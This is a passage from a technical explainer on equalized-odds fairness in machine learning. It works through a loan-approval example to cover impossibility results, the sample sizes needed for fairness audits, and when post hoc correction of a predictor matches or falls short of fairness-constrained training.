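Tang and Zhang's positive result is consistent with this because they require only that a predictor depend on its inputs, while Pinzón and colleagues require it to be more accurate than any constant predictor. In this example, the bank could approve all high-income women, 72% of high-income men and 40% of low-income men. Men and women would then both have a true positive rate of 52% and a false positive rate of 44%. The rule is informative and satisfies equalized odds, but it is right only 53% of the time.

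A fair predictor can still be useful if the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a default costs the bank twice what a repaid loan earns. Approving everyone then loses as much as 40 repaid loans earn, refusing everyone earns nothing, and the 53% rule earns about as much as 20 repaid loans. Pinzón and colleagues' theorem is about accuracy, so it does not show that every fair predictor is worthless.

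They also found that the conflict with equal opportunity cannot arise if each group contains some people who are more likely than not to repay and some who are more likely than not to default. An earlier version of the paper, *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021), has a simple proof. If refusing everyone is the best constant predictor, the bank can approve a small fraction of the likely repayers in each group, choosing the fractions so that the true positive rates match. Each approval is more likely right than wrong, so accuracy rises. If approving everyone is best, the bank can refuse some likely defaulters instead.

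For equalized odds, that condition is not enough. Suppose half of the applicants are men. Half of the men have a 45% chance of repaying, and the other half have a 55% chance. One woman in ten has a 60% chance, and the rest have about a 4% chance. Both groups meet the condition. Overall, 30% of applicants repay, so a fair rule is more accurate than refusing everyone only if its true positive rate is more than 7/3 of its false positive rate. For men, that ratio can't exceed 55/45, or about 1.2. Equalized odds requires the same rates for women, so no fair rule is more accurate than refusing everyone.

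Pinzón and colleagues had to alter the Adult census dataset to produce the conflict with real data. They kept six columns, reduced each to two values and randomly lowered the rate of positive outcomes by 30% for both sexes. They expect real datasets to avoid the problem if the features carry enough information about the outcome.

### Sample arithmetic and population structure compared

| Cause of triviality | More data | Randomizing | A small tolerance |
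|---|---|---|---|
| Sample cell counts have no large common factor | Does not reliably help | Removes the obstacle for expected rates | Removes the obstacle |
| Features are too coarse for a deterministic rule | Does not help | Helps if the features are informative in every group | Helps only if it covers the mismatch, which is 20 points in the guarantor example |
| A linear score must match at every threshold | Does not help | Adding noise to an unfair linear score does not help, but a more flexible randomized rule may | Still requires a special distribution |
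| Fair rules are less accurate than a constant | Does not help | Does not help | Helps slightly: a one-point gap raises accuracy from 65% to 65.06% in the example of 800 applicants |

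## Approximate equalized odds and the data needed to check it

Because exact equality rules out most useful predictors, Woodworth and colleagues allow the groups' rates to differ by a tolerance α. A predictor is α-discriminatory on the population if

Γ(Ŷ) = max |γ_y0 − γ_y1| ≤ α, taking the larger of the gaps for y = 0 and y = 1.

It is α-discriminatory on a sample S if the same is true of the sample rates:

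Γ^S(Ŷ) = max |γ^S_y0 − γ^S_y1| ≤ α.

In the loan example, the original rule has a gap of 15 percentage points in true positive rates and 27.5 points in false positive rates, so Γ^S is 0.275. A smaller α means a fairer rule. An exactly fair rule is 0-discriminatory, and every rule is 1-discriminatory. A rule is "at least α-discriminatory" if Γ is α or more.

### Why the tolerance applies within each cell

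The definition compares conditional rates, meaning shares of a cell. An alternative would be to compare shares of the whole population. Equalized odds holds exactly when, in every cell,

P(Ŷ = 1, Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y) × P_ya,

so a bank might ask only that the two sides differ by no more than α. Woodworth and colleagues reject such definitions because they leave rare cells unprotected. Suppose α is 0.1 and men who repay make up 1% of all applicants. For that cell, both sides of the equation lie between 0 and 0.01, so they can't differ by more than a tenth of the tolerance. The bank could refuse every man who would repay, approve every woman who would, and still pass. Under the conditional definition, this rule has a gap of 100 points.

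In general, the difference between the two sides is the conditional gap multiplied by P_y0·P_y1/(P_y0 + P_y1), a factor that is always smaller than the share of the rarer cell. Other measures have the same weakness. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) discusses one that multiplies each group's gap in approval rates by the group's share of the population, and repeats an earlier objection that it may fail to protect small groups. Weighting by size does track how many people a rule harms, and the weighted gap is easier to estimate. But equalized odds is supposed to protect people in small groups as much as those in large ones, and only the conditional version does that.

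### What a pass or a flag means

Woodworth and colleagues propose checking a predictor against a tolerance of α by flagging it if Γ^S exceeds α/2. With α = 0.1, the bank flags a rule if either of its sample gaps is more than five points. Given enough data, this test will almost always pass an exactly fair rule and flag a rule that is at least α-discriminatory. This guarantee doesn't cover rules in between. If a rule's only gap on the population is exactly five points, the test flags it about half the time, however large the sample.

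A pass is therefore evidence that the gap is below ten points, but a flag is evidence only that the gap isn't zero. A regulator who wants to show that a bank's gap exceeds ten points needs a higher threshold, such as a sample gap of 15 points with the same amount of data.

With too little data, neither test result is reliable. Suppose the balanced rule in the loan example is exactly fair on the population, with rates of 80% and 30%. In samples with the example's cell counts, the test would still flag the rule more than 40% of the time, mostly because each sample includes only 100 women who default.

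*Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* audits a model that predicts which students will withdraw from a course. The model's true positive rate was 3.6 points higher for disabled students than for others, and its false positive rate was 2.3 points higher. It would pass the test with α = 0.1, a tolerance of 10 points. But the 95% interval for the true positive gap runs from −5.0 to 13.6 points, so the data are compatible with both exact equality and a gap above the tolerance.

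### How much data is enough

Lemma 2 in the paper bounds how far the sample gap can be from the population gap. For a predictor fixed in advance and any δ below 1/2, if n > 8 log(8/δ) / min P_ya, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Γ − Γ^S| ≤ 2 √(log(16/δ) / (n · min P_ya)),

where min P_ya is the share of the smallest cell and log is the natural logarithm. The proof has three steps.

1. The number of people in a cell, n_ya, varies by chance around n·P_ya. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sum of independent yes-or-no events is likely to fall below its mean, shows that n_ya is less than half its expected value with probability at most exp(−n·P_ya/8). The condition on n keeps this below δ/8.
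2. Given the people in the cell, the sample rate is an average of n_ya independent decisions. Hoeffding's inequality, a similar bound for averages, shows that it misses the true rate by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−2t²·n_ya). If the cell has at least half its expected size, this is at most 2 exp(−t²·n·P_ya).
3. By the triangle inequality, the error in a gap is at most the sum of the errors in its two rates. If all four rates are within t of the truth, Γ^S is therefore within 2t of Γ. Setting t² = log(16/δ)/(n · min P_ya) makes the chances of failure in the four cells add up to at most δ.

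Lemma 1 follows. The test works if Γ^S is within α/2 of Γ, and applying Lemma 2 with δ/2 in place of δ shows that this is likely enough when

n > 16 log(32/δ) / (α² · min P_ya).

Both lemmas assume that the bank did not use the sample to choose the predictor.

Suppose the bank wants to detect a gap of ten percentage points (α = 0.1) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), and the smallest cell contains 5% of applicants. Then log(32/δ) is about 6.46, and Lemma 1 requires about 207,000 applicants, including about 10,300 in the smallest cell. Few lenders could supply data on that many applicants from every group.

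Statisticians who plan audits usually get much smaller numbers by treating the sample rates as normally distributed. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula of this kind. For two cells with m people each and approval rates near γ, it becomes

m = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2γ(1 − γ) / α²,

where z₁ depends on how often the auditor is willing to flag a fair rule and z₂ on how often the auditor is willing to miss a gap of α. Rates near 50% are the hardest to estimate. With γ = 0.5 and both z's equal to 1.96, m is about 770.

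| Calculation, for α = 0.1 and rates near 50% | People in the smallest cell | Applicants needed if that cell is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 1, δ = 0.05 | 10,300 | 207,000 |
| Normal approximation, 5% chance of flagging a fair rule on either outcome | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Normal approximation, 5% chance on one outcome | 770 | 15,400 |
| The same, but accepting a 20% chance of missing the gap | 390 | 7,800 |

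Lemma 1 requires about 13 times as many people as the 770. A factor of two comes from allowing for a cell with only half its expected size. Another factor of two comes from using the triangle inequality, which assumes the worst case, where the errors in the two groups' rates are as large as possible and in opposite directions. Independent errors usually partly cancel. The remaining factor of about 3.4 arises because Hoeffding's inequality is looser than the normal approximation and because the proof divides δ among many possible failures.

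Most of the 207,000 therefore comes from loose bounds in the proof. This doesn't harm the theory, which needs a guarantee that holds for every population and shows how the requirement grows as α or the smallest cell shrinks. But a bank that treated 207,000 as a practical minimum might wrongly give up on an audit it could carry out. For the loan example's 1,000 applicants, Lemma 2 guarantees only that the sample gap is within 48 points of the true gap, while the normal approximation gives a margin of about 11 points for the false positive gap.

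The approximation can fail in cells with few people or with rates close to 0 or 1, where exact binomial calculations are safer. It also depends on guesses about the rates, which Singh and colleagues suggest taking from training data, earlier audits or a small pilot study.

### Why much less data will not do

Woodworth and colleagues call the dependence on the smallest cell unavoidable, but they prove only that their sample size is sufficient. A standard argument about coins shows that a similar sample size is also necessary.

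Suppose the bank knows that the rule approves exactly half of the men who default. It also knows that the rule approves either half of the women who default, which would be fair, or a share of 1/2 + α. All other rates are the same in both cases, so only the decisions about women who default can help the bank tell the cases apart. If the sample contains m such women, this is the same problem as using m flips to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + α.

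*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) has a proof that covers every possible way of deciding. It measures the evidence from one flip by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. This divergence is proportional to α² when α is small and adds up over independent flips, so the probability of any test outcome, such as a flag, differs between the two cases by at most 2α√m. A test that is right 95% of the time in both cases must flag the unfair rule at least 95% of the time and the fair rule at most 5% of the time, a difference of at least 0.9. So m must be at least 0.2/α², or about 21 women for α = 0.1.

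The constant is loose in this direction too, since by the normal approximation the bank would need about 270 women. But the required sample size does grow with 1/α², so halving the tolerance quadruples it. *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011) gives a matching result for a fair coin, where about log(1/δ)/α² flips are necessary and sufficient, up to a constant. Since a random sample contains about n·P_ya people from a cell, n must be of order 1/(α²·P_ya), as in Lemma 1.

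This describes the worst case. Suppose the bank knew that the rule approved no men who default. If the rule approved 10% of women who default, the bank would need a sample of only 29 such women to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one approval.

When one cell is rare, the bank can also reduce the sample it needs by drawing from each cell separately. If its files record how past loans ended, it can draw 770 from each of the four cells, or 3,080 in total, instead of 15,400 at random. This works only if the rare cell has 770 files. Otherwise the bank has to collect more data. Woodworth and colleagues count this as an advantage of their definition because it gives decision-makers a reason to seek out data on minorities.

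### Intersecting groups

Woodworth's definition covers two groups. A natural extension to more groups is to limit the largest gap between any two, but the number of cells grows quickly. The COMPAS data that Ferrara and colleagues used have six categories of race, three of age and two of sex. Crossing them gives 36 groups and, with two outcomes, 72 cells. Even if all the cells were the same size, each would contain only 1.4% of defendants, and an auditor would need about 55,000 defendants to have 770 in each.

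In real data, the cells are far from equal in size. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a dataset of 20,413 patients for predicting acute kidney injury. A random sample of 511 patients, the minimum for building the model according to one standard tool, would include about 370 White, 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. If a fifth of each group developed the injury, an auditor would have to estimate each group's true positive rate from only about eight Black patients and two or three Asian patients.

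Below a certain size, a group can't provide statistically significant evidence of unfairness, which Ferrara and colleagues call a resolution limit. They calculated it for approval rates, but the same arithmetic applies within a cell. If a rule refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the difference is significant at the 5% level. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a group's gap that sampling error can't explain at a chosen confidence level. If the confidence interval includes zero, the score is zero, so a very small group may score zero because of a lack of data rather than fair treatment.

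Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor compares each of the 36 groups with everyone else on both outcomes, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an exactly fair rule will fail an average of 3.6 of the 72 comparisons.

Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, proved that when groups are equally common, any test of whether the largest gap for any group is zero or at least ε needs a random sample of order |G|/ε², where |G| is the number of groups. They propose a weaker standard that limits the average gap among, for example, the worst-treated quarter of groups. The required sample then grows at most with the square root of |G|, and it need not grow with |G| if the auditor can choose which groups to sample.

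However, that last result requires a sample of order 1/ε⁴. For a gap of ten points, this is 10,000 times a constant, compared with 100 times |G| for the ordinary standard, so the weaker standard may need less data only when there are a hundred groups or more. It can also miss severe unfairness to a single small group, which the conditional definition was meant to prevent.

### Sample sizes in recent audits

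Calling a model fair because an audit found no significant difference between groups is a common mistake, since with little data hardly any difference reaches statistical significance. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026), a study of health care models, recommends reversing the burden of proof. The auditor first decides how large a difference is acceptable, then declares the model fair only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin.

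If the bank applied this test to the balanced rule with a margin of ten points, the interval for the false positive gap would run from about −9 to 9 points, and the rule would pass. But it would pass only because the two sample rates are identical, and a sample gap of one point would make it fail. An exactly fair rule would pass only about one time in ten.

Watson and colleagues calculated how many patients an auditor needs for an 80% chance of declaring a truly fair model fair. Their margin allows one group's rate to be between 0.80 and 1.25 times the other's. In the default case, the disadvantaged group is a quarter of patients, a quarter of each group has the disease, and the true positive rate is 75%.

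| Share of patients with the disease | Patients needed to show equal true positive rates | Of these, disadvantaged patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,700 | 77 |
| 10% | 3,100 | 78 |
| 25% | 1,200 | 75 |
| 50% | 600 | 75 |

The last column, which multiplies out their figures, hardly changes. The total varies fiftyfold because the auditor has to find about 75 people in the smallest cell, however rare such people are. That is far fewer than 770 because the margin is wide. If the true positive rate is 75% in one group, any rate between 60% and 94% in the other is within the margin.

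With ratios, the verdict also depends on whether the auditor compares true positive rates or false negative rates, which are one minus the true positive rates. To show equal false negative rates, the auditor would need about 11,100 patients instead of 1,200, because the margin of 0.80 to 1.25 then allows only rates between 20% and 31%. In one of the study's examples, a model predicts whether colorectal cancer will return, and the data cover 1,981 non-White and 2,249 White patients. With that many patients, an auditor has a high chance of showing equal true positive rates but almost no chance of showing equal false negative rates. Differences, as in α-discrimination, avoid this problem because the gap between groups is the same size for both rates. But they can be too lenient when errors are rare. With α = 0.1, a rule may wrongly approve 1% of one group and 10% of another.

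The other example is a model that detects a mutation in lung cancer from pathology slides. Of 1,465 patients, 6.1% had Asian ancestry, and only about 22 patients in that group would be expected to have the mutation. The data could probably show equal specificity (the share of patients without the mutation whom the model correctly classifies), and therefore equal false positive rates, but not equal true positive rates.

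Large datasets do not always show whether a model meets the tolerance either. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) audited models on public data about mortgages, hospital readmissions, income and employment, with about 20,000 to 76,000 test records per task. Of 60 pass-or-fail verdicts, 17 had a sampling interval that included the five-point tolerance. When Zhang and Chu ran the same models at lower numerical precision, as companies often do to save computing power, 6 of those 17 verdicts changed, and none of the other 43 did.

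## Correcting a finished predictor, and when that fails

A bank that finds its rule unfair can change some of the rule's answers instead of training a new one, which is called post hoc correction. Sometimes it has no alternative because, as Narla points out, a vendor may retrain the model on its own schedule, or an interface may return predictions without showing how the model works. Hardt and colleagues showed how to find the best correction and proved that it loses nothing if the finished predictor is a good enough score. Woodworth and colleagues found that in some cases even the best correction is no better than a coin flip. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how much information about each applicant the finished predictor retains.

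### Four probabilities

Hardt and colleagues call a predictor Ỹ derived if it depends only on the original prediction and the protected attribute, plus chance. It never looks at the features X. If the original prediction Ŷ is a yes or no, a derived predictor can tell apart only four kinds of applicant: approved men, refused men, approved women and refused women. The bank therefore has four numbers to choose, the probabilities of approving each kind:

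p_ŷa = P(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a).

The new group rates follow from the old ones:

γ_ya(Ỹ) = p_1a × γ_ya(Ŷ) + p_0a × (1 − γ_ya(Ŷ)).

These rates and the expected loss are linear in the four probabilities, and equalized odds adds two linear equations. Finding the best correction is therefore a small linear program, which a computer solves almost instantly. The bank needs past data on Ŷ, A and Y to set the probabilities, but only Ŷ and A to apply them.

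Each group can be plotted as a point, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. As the two probabilities for men vary between 0 and 1, the men's point covers a parallelogram, as in the guarantor example, and the women's point covers another as theirs vary. The probabilities for men do not affect the rates for women, so the bank can move both groups to any point in the overlap, and it picks the one with the lowest loss.

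Suppose the original rule in the loan example has the same error rates in the population as in the sample. Its false and true positive rates are then 12.5% and 75% for men, and 40% and 90% for women. The best point in the overlap has a false positive rate of 36.4% and a true positive rate of 81.8%. To reach this point, the bank randomly refuses one in eleven of the women the rule approved and randomly approves three in eleven of the men it refused. The bank's errors rise from 180 to 236 per 1,000 applicants.

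The balanced rule is also fair and makes only 230 errors, but the bank cannot derive it from the original rule. At a false positive rate of 30%, no rule derived from the original has a true positive rate above 67.5% for women, while the balanced rule's is 80%. The balanced rule must use information about the women that the original rule's answers do not contain.

### Group thresholds for a score

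A score R gives the bank more options than a yes-or-no prediction. For each group, every threshold produces a false positive rate and a true positive rate, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The bank can also mix two thresholds, for example by refusing men who score below 600, approving those above 650, and approving those in between with probability 40%. Mixing lets it reach every point between the diagonal and the group's curve, as well as points that fill any dips in the curve.

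A fair rule has to lie under the curves of all groups. The best fair rules therefore follow whichever curve is lowest at each false positive rate, so the group that the score predicts worst limits the accuracy for every group. This limit greatly reduced the lender's profit in Hardt and colleagues' study of credit scores, where a loan to a defaulter cost about 4.6 times as much as a refusal to a repayer. The score predicted default best for white borrowers, but equalized odds put all four racial groups at a point below every group's curve. Equal opportunity only requires the groups' points to be at the same height, so each group can stay on its own curve without a lottery. The lender kept 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity and 80.2% under equalized odds.

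### Why a good enough score loses nothing

Let R* be each applicant's true probability of repaying given X and A. This is the Bayes optimal predictor under the squared loss. Hardt and colleagues proved that some predictor derived from R* and A has the lowest loss of all predictors that satisfy equalized odds, including those that use X directly.

Any fair rule, however complicated, can be replaced by a lottery that uses only R* and A. We sort the applicants into classes with the same sex and the same R*. If the rule approves 40% of the women whose chance of repaying is 70%, the lottery approves each woman in that class with probability 40%, and we do the same for every other class. Everyone within a class is equally likely to repay, so X contains no further information about who will. The original rule therefore approves repayers and defaulters within a class at the same rate, and so does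 the lottery. This gives the lottery the same group rates and the same expected loss as the original rule.

No bank knows R* exactly, so Hardt and colleagues also proved an approximate version. For a given cell and threshold, the share of the cell that scores above the threshold may differ between a score R and R*. If d is the largest such difference over all cells and thresholds, and the loss is between 0 and 1, the best fair predictor derived from R has an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above the optimum. If d is one percentage point, correction adds at most 2.8 errors per 100 applicants. Hardt and colleagues took this to justify training without any fairness constraint and correcting afterwards.

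### A correction no better than a coin flip

Example 1 in Woodworth et al. is a population of applicants with one yes-or-no feature X. Half of the applicants repay. A agrees with Y for a fraction 1 − ε of all applicants, X agrees with Y for a fraction 1 − 2ε, and X and A are independent given Y. With ε = 0.1, A agrees with Y for 90% of applicants and X does for 80%.

To apply this to loans, let X = 1 mean that the applicant has a guarantor. Suppose 90% of repayers are women and 90% of defaulters are men. Among both women and men, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have a guarantor.

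| Applicants | Repay | Default | Probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a guarantor | 360 | 10 | 0.97 |
| Women without a guarantor | 90 | 40 | 0.69 |
| Men with a guarantor | 40 | 90 | 0.31 |
| Men without a guarantor | 10 | 360 | 0.03 |

The most accurate yes-or-no rule approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay, which here means all of the women and none of the men, so Ŷ = A. It is wrong about only 100 of the 1,000 applicants, but it violates equalized odds as much as a rule can, since its true and false positive rates are both 100% for women and 0% for men.

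The original predictor gives all women the same answer and all men the same answer. When the bank corrects it, the derived rule therefore has to approve everyone within a group with the same probability, whether or not they would repay. Each group's parallelogram has collapsed onto the diagonal, and equalized odds then requires the probability to be the same for men and women. Any rule that meets this requirement is wrong for half of the applicants.

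Yet the bank has a good fair rule available, which is to approve everyone with a guarantor. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, and the bank is wrong about 200 applicants. The difference between the two rules grows as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.01, the guarantor rule is wrong about 2% of applicants, while the corrected rule is still wrong about 50%.

The hinge loss leads to the same failure, even though it allows real-valued scores. With outcomes coded as +1 and −1, the score that minimizes the expected hinge loss is +1 for anyone more likely than not to repay and −1 for everyone else. This score is again just A. The guarantor rule has a hinge loss of 4ε, or 0.4. The best correction of the hinge-optimal score gives everyone a score of zero, which has a hinge loss of 1.

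### Correcting the probabilities instead

Suppose the bank's predictor had returned the probabilities in the last column of the table. The bank could then approve women who score above 0.8 and men who score above 0.1. This matches the guarantor rule without a lottery, since the women at 0.97 and the men at 0.31 are exactly the applicants with a guarantor. By Hardt and colleagues' guarantee, no fair rule makes fewer errors.

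The counterexample therefore does not contradict the guarantee. The bank needs to distinguish women with a 0.97 probability of repaying from those at 0.69, but the yes-or-no rule gives both groups a yes. By Hardt and colleagues' measure, this rule is as far from R* as a score can be. A yes counts as a score of 1, so the rule puts every woman above a threshold of 0.98, while no woman's true probability of repaying is that high. The difference at that threshold is 100 percentage points, so d is 1. The guarantee then allows an extra loss of more than 1, which is larger than any possible extra loss.

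Correcting a score can also be useless even when the score is well calibrated. If the bank gave every woman a score of 0.9 and every man a score of 0.1, both scores would be calibrated, because 450 of the 500 women and 50 of the 500 men repay. But the scores would contain no information beyond the applicant's sex. A better check is whether X still helps to predict repayment among applicants of the same sex with the same score. If it does, the score has lost information that a fair rule might need.

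Woodworth and colleagues add that the guarantee extends from the squared loss to any strictly convex loss, one whose graph has no straight stretches. This claim is slightly too broad, because the loss also needs to be smooth. Adding 0.01r² to the hinge loss makes it strictly convex, but the optimal score is still exactly 1 for everyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.51. The women at 0.97 and at 0.69 would again get the same score.

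Correction fails completely in Example 1 because sex predicts repayment better than everything else the bank knows. If the guarantor were the better predictor, the most accurate rule would be to approve everyone with a guarantor, and there would be nothing to correct. A real rule usually draws on many features, so its predictions normally keep some information about who will repay within each group, and correction loses only part of the achievable accuracy. In the loan example, the corrected rule made six more errors per 1,000 applicants than the balanced rule.

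Even when correction works, the fair rule may be unattractive. Here it approves 130 men with a 31% chance of repaying and refuses 130 women with a 69% chance, which raises the bank's errors from 100 to 200. Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection to equalized odds applies fully to this rule, and a better correction method cannot remove it.

### When the hypothesis class discards the information

The squared loss does not always protect the bank, because the guarantee assumes a learner that can reach R*. With limited data, a learner has to restrict its hypothesis class to avoid overfitting. In Example 2, Woodworth and colleagues keep the same population and let the class consist of linear scores with a limit on the total size of the weights:

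w₁X + w₂A + b, where |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ 1/2 − 2ε.

With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.3, though the example works for any ε between 0.08 and 0.25. Without a limit, the score with the lowest squared loss is about 0.28X + 0.67A + 0.03. Its four values equal the probabilities in the table, so group thresholds would recover the guarantor rule. Under the limit, the loss is lowest with all of the weight on A, because A is the better predictor. The resulting score is 0.3A + 0.35, which is 0.65 for every woman and 0.35 for every man.

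| Score | Squared loss with ε = 0.1 | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Best score under the limit, 0.3A + 0.35 | 0.1525 | No |
| Same weight on the guarantor, 0.3X + 0.35 | 0.1825 | Yes |
| Correction of the best score, always 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |

(Woodworth and colleagues print the bound for the fair score as 1/16 + 3ε/2 + 3ε², which would be 0.2425 here. The last term should have a minus sign.)

Limiting the number of features instead of the size of the weights leads to the same problem. If a linear score may use only one feature, the learner picks A and gets 0.8A + 0.1, with a squared loss of 0.09. The fair score 0.6X + 0.2 has a loss of 0.16, but correcting the learner's score again produces a constant, with a loss of 0.25.

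Woodworth and colleagues conclude that a learner generally has to account for fairness during training to achieve both accuracy and fairness. They still use correction as the second half of their own learning procedure. Under their weaker condition, equalized correlations, correcting the best linear predictor loses nothing.

The paper's conclusion is right for the worst case, but the examples also suggest getting a better score and then correcting it. In Example 2, a slightly looser limit would be enough. X receives no weight until the limit reaches about 0.385, and a small weight just above that. Within each sex, people with a guarantor then score slightly higher than people without one, so group thresholds recover the guarantor rule completely. With a finite sample, however, the bank might estimate such a small weight as zero or give it the wrong sign.

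### Training with all the features

In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang prove a general result in favour of training. A learner that trains under the fairness constraint can choose a separate approval probability for every combination of group and features, while correcting a yes-or-no rule allows one only for every combination of group and original answer. They show that correction can reach exactly the fair pairs of rates that training could reach if repayers and defaulters in the same group with the same original answer had to have the same average probability of approval.

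The guarantor rule in Example 1 breaks this restriction. The original predictor gave all women the same answer, but the guarantor rule approves 80% of those who repay and 20% of those who default. Training under equalized odds doesn't impose this restriction, so with the same loss function, the best predictor trained this way is always at least as good as the best correction of a yes-or-no rule.

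The theorem compares the best results possible with full knowledge of the population. It doesn't cover the difficulty of finding the best constrained predictor or the errors of estimating it from a sample. It also assumes that training can produce any randomized function of X and A. If the hypothesis class contains only deterministic rules, a corrected predictor may do better than any fair member of the class because it can randomize. The theorem is about yes-or-no answers. Tang and Zhang note that a score contains more information than a yes-or-no answer, and they consider Hardt and colleagues' guarantee complementary to their own result.

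In experiments with logistic regression on several real datasets, Hardt and colleagues' correction violated equalized odds less than any other method, but it did not have the lowest error. It is hard to draw a conclusion from this because the methods ended up at different levels of unfairness, and a method that tolerates more unfairness can normally make fewer errors.

### Eleven thousand models

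Hundreds of papers after 2016 proposed methods meant to improve on correction. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identified two faults in the usual comparisons. Researchers often compared a correction that enforced exact equality with training methods that allowed some gap. The methods being compared also started from different underlying models, so one could look fairer at a given accuracy only because it started with a better score.

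To remove the first fault, Cruz and Hardt extended correction to approximate equalized odds. For each group, the bank chooses a false and a true positive rate that together give a point under that group's ROC curve. It chooses these points to minimize the total expected loss, with neither rate differing by more than r between any two groups. Here r plays the role of α. Once randomization has made the curves concave, all of these conditions are linear, so this is again a linear program.

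The loan example shows how much a tolerance can help. With r = 0.1, the bank keeps its decisions about women unchanged and approves, at random, one in five of the men it had refused.

| Rule | Men: true positive rate, false positive rate | Women: true positive rate, false positive rate | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75%, 12.5% | 90%, 40% | 180 |
| Corrected to within ten points | 80%, 30% | 90%, 40% | 200 |
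| Corrected exactly | 81.8%, 36.4% | 81.8%, 36.4% | 236 |

Exact correction adds 56 errors, while correction that allows a gap of up to ten points adds only 20. Comparing exact correction with a training method that left a ten-point gap would therefore make correction look much worse than it is. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, a tolerance of five points removed the need for a lottery.

For the second fault they introduced "unprocessing", which means choosing the group thresholds that give a model its highest accuracy with no fairness limit. They did this for every model, including those trained for fairness. This showed how good each underlying score was. They then corrected the model with the most accurate score to every level of tolerance and compared the results with all the other models on test data.

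They ran this experiment in 11 settings on 6 datasets, most of them from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with 49,000 to 2.3 million records each. In each setting they trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of ordinary learning methods and fairness methods with 50 configurations each. The ordinary methods were logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The fairness methods altered either the data or the training. In every setting, the most accurate model, once corrected, matched or beat all the others at every level of unfairness, within 95% confidence intervals.

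Despite this result, a bank may still have reason to consider fairness in training. In the main experiment, which covered five census tasks and four racial groups, an ordinary model produced the most accurate score on only two tasks. On two others, the best score came from a method that removes correlations between race and the other features before training, and on the fifth, from a method that trains under a fairness constraint. All five top-scoring models used gradient boosting. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the fairness methods may have benefited from extra computing time, since one of them took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. They advise taking the best available score, whichever method produced it, and then setting group thresholds.

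Cruz and Hardt write that Woodworth and colleagues' "clever counterexamples" did not seem to arise in their own data. They think this may be because gradient boosting on large tables produces scores close to R*, the case Hardt and colleagues' guarantee covers. Example 1 could not have arisen in their experiment, because they corrected scores and not yes-or-no answers. Something like Example 2 could have occurred, but a learner with hundreds of thousands of records has little need for a tight limit on its weights. The experiment is strong evidence about large tabular datasets, but Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they left out the popular German Credit dataset partly because it has only 1,000 records.

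### Small samples, synthetic data and images

Correction is harder with a small sample because the score is further from R* and the bank has fewer people in each cell from whom to estimate the thresholds. But training under a constraint requires estimating the same rates as well as a whole model, so it is not obvious which method a small sample affects more.

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, used simulations to compare training a model under equalized odds with correcting an ordinary model using group thresholds. They generated data with three features, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and then deleted some of the positive examples from a minority group. Under these conditions, training under equalized odds should in theory recover the classifier that is best on the undamaged data. The trained model agreed with that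 classifier on average on 84% of test cases with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. Correcting an ordinary model gave very similar results.

The two methods performed differently when Akpinar and colleagues damaged the data in other ways. When they replaced one feature with zeros for part of the minority, constrained training stayed closer to the best classifier, which they attribute to its being better at giving up a little fairness for accuracy. This is the first of the faults that Cruz and Hardt described a year later, so the result may reflect a difference in how much unfairness each method allowed rather than a weakness of correction.

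Narla applied correction to real datasets, the smallest of which had 395 records of school students' mathematics results. Correction made matters worse in many cases, but Narla compared the corrected models only with uncorrected ones, so these cases do not show that training would have done better.

An organization that cannot share its records may release synthetic ones, with enough noise added to protect the privacy of the people in the originals. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared fairness methods for models trained on such data and found correction after training the most reliable kind overall. Equalized odds correction was stable at different levels of privacy, but a variant that also tries to preserve calibration was the least predictable. Correction has an advantage here because it does not require retraining on the noisy records.

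Other recent work suggests that the choice between training and correction matters less if the correction has enough information. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) turns training methods into corrections by first fitting a model for performance alone, then adjusting its predictions for fairness. The paper bounds how much this split can reduce performance, and in practice the adjusted models matched those trained for fairness almost exactly.

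Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, reach a similar theoretical conclusion for predictions with more than two possible answers. They construct two methods, one applied during training and one applied afterwards, and prove that both converge to the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness as the amount of data grows. The second starts from estimated probabilities rather than final answers, so it keeps the information that the yes-or-no rule in Example 1 lost.

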